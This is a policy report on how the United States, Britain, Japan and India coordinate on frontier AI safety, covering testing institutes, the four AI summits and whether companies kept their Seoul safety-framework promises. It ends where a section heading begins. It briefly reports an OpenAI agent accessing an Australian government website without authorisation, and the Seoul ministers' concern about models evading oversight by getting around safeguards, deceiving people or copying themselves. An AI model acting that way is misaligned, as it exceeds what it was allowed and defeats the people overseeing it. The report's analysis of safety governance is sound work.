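# How the United States, Britain, Japan and India coordinate on frontier AI safety, and what has come of it

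## Who is trying to coordinate what, and by which means?

Since 2023 the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India have tried to align how they test the most capable AI systems and what they ask of the companies that build them. They have met at summits, signed statements and memoranda, and founded or announced government institutes to do the testing. Three of the four belong to a standing network of such institutes. None of the four has given its institute a legal right to inspect a company's model, so the effort depends on the consent of others, mostly a few American companies and the US government.

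### Frontier AI and how governments test it

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike a system built only to recognise number plates, a general-purpose model can write software, draft letters and, working as an *agent*, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, and the American companies that recur in this report are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now, so an agreement about frontier AI covers a different set of systems every year even if its wording stays the same.

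An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards work. The tester writes a set of tasks, runs the model on them, usually many times, and scores the results by rules fixed in advance. To test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a tester can have it attack a practice network with known flaws and count how many it exploits. For biological and chemical weapons, a real test would be too dangerous, so testers often measure *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a harmless stand-in task with the model than without it. To test safeguards, a *red team* of testers tries to trick the model into complying with dangerous requests that its developers trained it to refuse.

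Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a broader brief than its American counterpart. It studies whether models can help with cyberattacks and how strong their safeguards are, but also whether models behave as their makers intend, whether they could evade human control, and how they might influence people's views. The American institute is part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST limits its national-security evaluations to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

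*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, compares AI testing with car safety testing. The US road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. None of the four governments sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release, and publication of AI test results is patchy. Testing methods are also less settled for AI than for car crashes. Two institutes can give one model the same task and get different scores because they worded the instructions differently, allowed different software tools or stopped after a different number of attempts. Much of the technical cooperation between governments concerns this problem.

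*Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model, while the developer can still fix a fault or postpone the launch. This timing matters most for an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall it after release. Once such a model is out, any government can test it without the developer's permission. The American institute did this with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. To test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic, a government needs the company to give it access.

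### Why one country's safety policy depends on another's

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.) Japan and India also rely on foreign companies for frontier models. But the models are used, and accidents happen, all over the world. In 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed information on an Australian government website without authorisation. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the incident in the October speech covered in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, and expected something similar in Britain. Japan's cabinet approved a revision to its national AI plan on 14 July 2026, only months after adopting the plan. The Nation's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* lists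 the arrival of Claude Mythos, a model from the San Francisco company Anthropic, among the reasons.

A foreign government that wants to examine such a model before release needs permission from both the developer and Washington. The developer has to agree because even AISI, the best-funded of the institutes, has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back until American authorities had cleared them, and Britain had to lobby for its access, according to a Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit. Asked whether the restored access would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

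The United States depends less on its partners than they do on it, but it also wants something from them. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of budget slides from June 2026, lists "global adoption of American AI" as one purpose of the money requested for the American institute. Governments are presumably more willing to buy a product they can check for themselves. But the institute also has a mandate to guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so its job includes resisting some of the rules its partners might want to write.

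### The four institutes

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and founded its AI safety institute the same month. The United States and Japan founded theirs in February 2024. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had given the instruction to create Japan's in December 2023. India announced an institute in January 2025. The American institute has had three names, of which CAISI, used from June 2025 until autumn 2026, is still the best known.

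The budget figures below for Britain and the United States come from AISI and from Gates and Szakal. The staff numbers come from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Japan's budget figure comes from its Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening the institute.

| | Britain (AISI) | United States (CAISI) | Japan's institute | India's institute |
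|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | February 2024 | February 2024 | Announced January 2025; awaiting formal constitution in October 2026 |
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
| Power to compel developers | None | None | None | None |
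| Budget | £66m a year | $11.0m; $28.0m requested for fiscal 2027 | ¥8.8bn, one-off, from the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget | – |
| Staff | About 200 | About 60 | About 30, some part-time | – |
| Unreleased models | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Yes, by voluntary agreement | No pre-release testing as of April 2026 | None known |
| Changes of name | AI Safety Institute until February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute until June 2025; officially CAISSI since autumn 2026 | None | None |

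The United States has the leading AI companies but spends the least on testing their models. ABC News put the American institute's allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at roughly $15 million for fiscal 2026 by including a share of a loan from a government technology fund, but that is still less than Britain spends. The British institute, AISI, also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing capacity, which is useful because large evaluations use a lot of computing.

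Japan's institute has ample funding but too few staff. The ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million at the exchange rates in the Cabinet Office's document, up from ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. Yet the institute had around 30 staff in March 2026, many on loan from other bodies, and it attributed its hiring difficulties partly to civil-service pay and conditions. The plan is to reach 60 staff within a year and 100 within three. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has set an eventual target of 200, explicitly to match Britain.

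The Cabinet Office said the institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or run its own evaluations, had not examined models for hidden backdoors, and had ended up mainly writing guides for companies. The institute counts an open-source testing tool, released in September 2025, among its achievements, but the Cabinet Office said the electronics company NEC and other contractors developed a tool of this kind and the institute published it under its own name. Officials arguing for a bigger budget have a reason to make the institute's current state look bad, but their description fits the staffing figures.

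None of the institutes is a regulator. JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes that Japan's institute issues no fines or approvals, but the Cabinet Office wants it to give technical help with government inquiries under the 2025 AI Act into matters such as deepfakes and discrimination in hiring. In Britain, Narayan promised in October 2026 to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

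In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order rules out licensing or preclearance, but lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine wondered whether officials would use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. September's instruction to OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that this concern was justified. The US government can steer a developer without a licensing law, and none of the other three governments has comparable leverage over an American company.

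The name changes reflected changes of purpose. When Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name in February 2025, the institute shifted its focus towards cyberattacks, chemical weapons and crime. Four months later the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* recast the American institute as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and the institute's work turned towards competitiveness and national security, including assessments of Chinese models.

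The second American renaming is much less significant than the first. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Researchers normally reserve that term for a hypothetical system that exceeds human ability, but the order gives it the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes. A US document about "super intelligence" is therefore about AI. CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

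The institute has had a bad year in other respects. One director lasted a few days in April, the next resigned after some months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior staff would transfer to the White House. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. ABC News also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on how safely AI systems perform no longer appeared. NIST is still taking comments, until February 2027, on the institute's draft guidance for measuring uplift, so foreign partners can read about American methods even though they see fewer American results.

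India has announced an AI safety institute, but little of it exists so far. On 1 October 2026, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if the country waited, others would decide what AI safety means for the developing world. For now, only the United States, Britain and Japan cooperate on technical work through their institutes, and India meets them mainly at summits and in bilateral talks.

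### From declarations to treaties

Governments can put an understanding into several forms, and these differ in how tightly they bind.

A *declaration* is the loosest means of coordination. Governments state shared aims, typically at the end of a summit, and a government that later ignores them risks only embarrassment.

A *voluntary commitment* is more definite, because a particular company or government publicly promises to do a particular thing, but breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. Leading AI companies made such commitments to the Biden administration about sharing details of their models. In September 2026, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary pact, but his administration has not said how it will check compliance. Under Japan's 2023 presidency, the G7's Hiroshima Process also produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers.

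A *memorandum of understanding* is a signed document that usually lists joint work, but it is not legally binding and either side can let it lapse. Institutes sign them with one another and with companies. Japan's institute signed one with Anthropic on 29 October 2025, called a "memorandum of cooperation". It covers sharing information about evaluations, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office does not list access to unreleased models among the memorandum's main items.

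A *standing network* has members, a coordinator and a schedule of meetings. It holds members to their commitments because colleagues will ask at the next meeting what became of the work. The main example is the group of ten government institutes launched in November 2024 and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists the United States, Britain and Japan among the members, with Britain as coordinator, but does not list India.

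A *treaty* is the only one of these forms that creates duties in international law. States usually consent to be bound after ratification at home. But its terms bind a private developer only when a government writes them into domestic law.

More binding instruments don't reliably achieve more. AISI's early access to American models is probably the most valuable thing any of the foreign institutes has, yet it depends on voluntary agreements that a company could end at any time.

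### Four tests for an agreement

To judge an effort at coordination by its results, it helps to ask four things.

- **Was something agreed?** There has to be a text, with named parties and an undertaking that an outsider could check. A promise to "deepen cooperation" barely qualifies.
- **Was it carried out?** The evidence is a test that somebody ran, a report that somebody published, or a meeting that produced more than a photograph.
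- **Did it change what a developer or government did?** This is the hardest to establish, because companies test their own models and might have acted the same way regardless.
- **Did it survive a change of government or a clash of interests?** Agreements are easy to keep while everyone still wants the same thing.

Suppose the British and Japanese institutes sign a memorandum with an American developer in January. Both will run the same cyberattack tests on each of its new models before release and swap scores within thirty days. These terms are specific enough to count as agreed. The developer releases four models during the year. The institutes test three of them and swap scores on two, so the memorandum is partly carried out. On one model, the British team finds a way past the safeguards, and the developer fixes the problem before release. The agreement changed something if the company's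 own staff had missed the problem, but not if they were already working on a fix. Outsiders may never learn which was the case.

In November the US government asks the developer to keep its next model inside the United States pending a review. Both institutes lose access, and nothing in the memorandum lets them object, so the memorandum fails on survival. If the US government had never asked, the result on survival would be "unknown" rather than a pass.

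## What did governments agree at the four AI summits?

Governments have held four AI summits: at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in New Delhi (February 2026). Each ended with at least one declaration. A declaration's value depends on how specific its wording is and which governments endorsed it.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The United States, Britain, Japan and India joined, as did China.

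In the most important paragraph, on frontier AI, the signatories identified two sources of danger. People might misuse a model on purpose, or a model might do things its makers did not want, which the signatories called "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They wrote that the most significant capabilities of these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and admitted that the risks were hard to predict because nobody fully understood those capabilities.

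The commitments the signatories made in response were much milder. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop "risk-based policies" that could differ according to national circumstances, and to support an international network of research on frontier safety. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not limit what a model may do or require any tests. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

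The Bletchley text also covers human rights, bias, privacy and the UN's development goals before it gets to frontier AI, and later discusses the gap between rich and poor countries.

A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The United States, Britain and Japan were in this group. India had signed the general warning about frontier AI but did not take part in this first discussion between governments and developers about how to test the models.

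### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, which produced a declaration by leaders, a statement by ministers and a set of commitments by companies. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both government texts. India joined only the ministers' statement.

The Seoul leaders' declaration had the same eleven parties as the Bletchley statement on testing. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", backed the creation of AI safety institutes, and annexed a statement on safety science that led to the international network of institutes. But they referred only to "the broad range of risks from AI" and did not mention catastrophe or severe harm. The agenda had already begun to widen in Seoul, before the Paris summit that people associate with the change.

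Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went much further the next day, and all four governments joined them. China took part in the discussions without signing. The ministers described two kinds of capability that could pose "severe risks":

- A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorists, in making or using chemical or biological weapons.
- A model might evade human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, by deceiving people, or by copying itself without permission.

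No other government text from the four summits is this specific about what could go wrong. The ministers also planned to identify *thresholds*, the points at which a model's risks would become severe unless somebody reduced them.

The British government overstated what countries agreed on risk thresholds. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says they agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The ministers wrote only that they planned to work on thresholds with companies and researchers, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, and a government could meet that commitment by circulating a discussion paper.

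In another passage, ministers recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations", but only for models developed in their own jurisdictions. Among the signatories, the United States develops most of these models, and the passage gave Britain, Japan and India no claim to examine American models.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the original sixteen companies. They include the American developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China, now called Z.ai. No Japanese or Indian company was among the sixteen, though more companies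 had joined by February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would handle severe risks. The commitments set out roughly how these frameworks should work.

The company first sets thresholds at which a model's risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It has to explain how it chose them and give specific examples. It then assesses each frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close the model is to a threshold. It also describes in advance the safeguards it would add to keep the risk below the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour or stronger protection against theft of the trained parameters.

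If a model reaches a threshold, the company may develop it further or release it only if it judges that the risk left after safeguards is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to enable someone with a bachelor's degree in biology to produce a dangerous virus. People with that background do far better on a harmless stand-in task with the new model than without it, so the model has reached the threshold. The company trains it to refuse such requests, adds a filter that blocks relevant answers, and asks a red team to get past both. If the red team fails, the company can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and release the model. If the red team keeps succeeding, the company has to hold the model back.

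Real thresholds are usually broader than this one. In a July 2026 overview of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic said its thresholds cover the production of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields such as AI development. It had revised the underlying policy in February 2026, which the Seoul commitments allow as long as the company explains the changes publicly.

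The obvious weakness of this freedom is that each company chooses its own thresholds, measures its own models and decides whether the remaining risk is small enough. It should take "input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate", but "as appropriate" gives it wide discretion. The commitments define a *home government* as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is the United States. The companies also promised to give trusted actors, including home governments, details too sensitive to publish, but Britain, Japan and India count as trusted actors only if a company treats them as such.

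Even so, these commitments, unlike any of the governments' own texts, include a condition under which somebody has to stop.

### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the third summit, which they called the AI Action Summit rather than the AI Safety Summit. The final statement, on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", has 60 signatories (58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission) in the copy published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Other counts go as high as 64, presumably because of late additions. Japan, India and China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain refused.

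The signatories set six priorities: to make AI more accessible; to keep it open, ethical and safe; to encourage innovation while "avoiding market concentration"; to shape its effects on work; to make it environmentally sustainable; and to coordinate international governance. They announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed plans for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

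The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The only risk they named was to "information integrity", roughly the risk of false or misleading content. The statement does not mention weapons, loss of control or frontier models. It also contains no proposals on thresholds, although ministers in Seoul had hoped to have some ready by then.

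A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but refused to sign because it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. This criticism was fair on the substance, since the statement included nothing about what governments would do about AI-assisted bioweapons or cyberattacks. A note at the top of the version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) restricts the statement to civil applications. But according to the same note, earlier summits took this approach too, and ministers in Seoul had still discussed weapons made by terrorists.

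The United States objected for nearly the opposite reason. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He spoke in general terms and did not list objections to the statement, so one can only guess which passages the administration disliked most. The most likely are those on market concentration, which most of the world would read as a reference to American companies, and those on international governance.

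Supporters of the Paris approach thought that AI governance had to cover more than the dangers of a few frontier models. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry co-chaired the summit's working group on governance, which brought together 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil-society organisations for seven months. Singh and Verdier wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group looked for consensus through a "broad lens", with safety frameworks as one topic among many. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made the moral case for this approach in a speech, saying that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warning of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots".

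This is a serious argument for a country with no frontier developer, which may well see being shut out of the technology as a more immediate problem than a catastrophe caused by someone else's model. But it only explains why the Paris statement included so much about access and development, not why governments left out severe risks, since ministers in Seoul had covered both.

### New Delhi, February 2026

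India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, and all four governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. India separately signed the US-led Pax Silica pact on the sidelines.

Reports disagree about how many countries and organisations endorsed the declaration because the number kept rising and some reports counted only countries. On 21 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsements, from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the total to 91 within three days, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list now published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development,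 a UN agency. The countries listed include the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

The declaration has seven pillars, which the Indian government called *chakras*. For each, the signatories pointed to a voluntary product such as a charter, a platform or a set of principles.

| Pillar | Aim | What the signatories pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Affordable access to AI | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
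| Economic growth and social good | Wider use of AI in the economy | A collection of successful uses for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trustworthy and robust systems | The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | Better access to research infrastructure | A network of institutions that use AI in science |
| Access for social empowerment | AI-based services for more people | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
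| Human capital | Skills and retraining | Principles for retraining and a guide to workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI that uses less energy | Principles and a guide to resilient infrastructure |

For most of these products, the signatories merely "take note", which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that something exists without promising to use it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which is fairly short. The governments only took note of the charter as a "voluntary and non-binding framework", but some commentary makes the declaration sound firmer. *The Big Picture* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, describes the charter as committing nations to expand affordable access.

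The declaration comes closest to frontier safety in its pillar on secure and trusted AI. The signatories agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that "enable innovation". The Trusted AI Commons might be useful to governments that cannot afford to build their own tests. But the declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "frontier" or "governance".

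The summit itself had little influence on this wording. A revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text. Delegates did talk about severe risks in New Delhi. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Fortune that people discussed everything from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever" (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). None of this reached the official outcome, probably because the text had been nearly final for more than a week.

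Companies separately made two promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

The first commitment is for companies to analyse how people use AI and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, so that governments can better judge the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The second is for companies to improve how they test their models in different languages and cultural contexts, especially those of developing countries. They are supposed to report progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima Process.

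Only the commitment on languages has much to do with safety. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi or Swahili if the developer never tested it there, so better multilingual testing could expose weaknesses. Ministers in Seoul had already asked for testing methods that take account of linguistic diversity. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless called the clear commitment by model providers the first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy for it.

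Neither New Delhi commitment sets a threshold or a condition for holding a model back. They do not replace the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic still listed among its obligations in July 2026. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune it was a good sign "that there were any commitments at all", and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding agreements.

### Did the summits water down safety?

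Set side by side, the government texts look like this.

| Text | US | Britain | Japan | India | Strongest wording on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | "the broad range of risks from AI" |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "severe risks", with weapons and loss of control as examples |
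| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes | "the risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "the potential security aspects" |

The wording on severe risks became more precise between Bletchley and the Seoul ministerial statement, and then almost disappeared. Models got far more capable over the same period, so a reduction in danger is unlikely to explain the change. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, favorably describes New Delhi as a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. Brakel saw the same shift as a failure.

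A more favourable reading is that the wider agenda kept more countries involved. The Asia Group argues that the non-binding approach made it easier for diverse nations to take part. Vaishnaw said after the summit that everyone had accepted the aim of bringing AI services to everyone in society, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. The list of signatories more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, which seems to support this reading.

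Strong language on risk did not stop China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia from signing the Bletchley Declaration, which included the word "catastrophic". The list of signatories was short mainly because Britain had invited a small group. Two of the four governments did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit, which had a broad agenda and hardly addressed severe risk.

The United States probably came back because the New Delhi Declaration required even less of it. The declaration omits the Paris statement's passages on market concentration, international governance and the UN, and refers instead to "national sovereignty" and industry-led measures. Nolan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech in New Delhi. His government still endorsed the declaration, which contained nothing that conflicted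 with his speech.

Britain's signature is harder to explain. Its objections to the Paris statement, that it was too vague on governance and said too little about national security, apply even more to the New Delhi Declaration, yet Britain endorsed it. Perhaps the government no longer expected a summit to deal with those questions. It may also have found it easier to refuse alongside the United States in Paris than alone in New Delhi.

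So safety was diluted, but only partly because the agenda widened. India and many other countries wanted more about access and development, and got it. But one text can cover both access and catastrophic risk, as the Bletchley Declaration did, and after the change of administration in Washington, the United States was much less likely to sign such a text again.

The dilution matters less to the United States, Britain and Japan, because their institutes can discuss severe risks elsewhere. India is outside the network of institutes, so it has the most to lose from summits that leave out frontier risks, even though it co-chaired one of the two that did so and hosted the other. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) looked to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI to turn the New Delhi principles into enforceable standards, which would have been difficult because the principles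 are entirely voluntary.

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its summit delegate. The two priorities are spreading the benefits of AI and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second brings back the word "safe", which the New Delhi Declaration left out.

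## Have the summit promises been kept?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But few of the frameworks contain everything the companies promised, and several leading developers have loosened the part that required them to stop. Governments kept one of their promises by producing a shared scientific report on the risks, but the United States declined to back the latest edition.

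### Who published a framework

The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025. Nine days after it passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise in public. It gave no company a grade above B- and gave six an F.

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks in 2023, used a more lenient standard, checking only whether a framework existed. About a month after the deadline, when there were twenty signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. The chip company NVIDIA later added a twelfth.

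Six signatories had published nothing by December 2025: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu of China, Inflection AI of the United States, Mistral AI of France, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight signatories failed to keep their commitments, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung are counted among them.

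At least one of the gaps remained in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Zhipu (now Z.ai), which makes GLM-5.2, still had no framework.

Some of the twelve frameworks would exist without the Seoul summit. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the summit. The other nine came afterwards, most of them in early February 2025. The deadline carried no penalty, and it seems to have worked only on companies that cared about their reputation at the Paris summit.

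### What the frameworks contain

The companies had also promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that nine of the twelve frameworks define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's G42.

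Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, graded the wording of all twelve frameworks, which METR did not do. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scores each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, and gives "we may consider" a lower score than "we will". The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions.

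The median framework scored 18%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

Low scores were likely from the start because the benchmark comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to work out their methods. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Because the scores are based only on the text of the frameworks, a careful company with a terse framework scores lower than a careless one with a detailed framework.

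xAI shows how far text and conduct can diverge. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded them, and when the final framework appeared in August the thresholds had gone. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish test results, although it had committed itself to sharing such results.

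The Future of Life Institute tries to grade what companies do as well as what they write. For its Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether one harsh grader lowered a company's average. The institute also campaigns on the dangers of AI, though the panel's judgments of the leading companies broadly match SaferAI's.

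| Company | SaferAI score for the framework | Institute's grade for the framework | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

(The other two companies in the index, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul commitments.)

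Companies' survey answers are weak evidence of whether they have kept their commitments. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on xAI's own survey answer. Eight months later the institute found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

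The 2026 index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all, in the Future of Life Institute's words, "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three parts in METR's comparison. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

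### How Anthropic and OpenAI handle a threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest-scoring frameworks, so the promise on intolerable risk ought to hold there if it holds anywhere.

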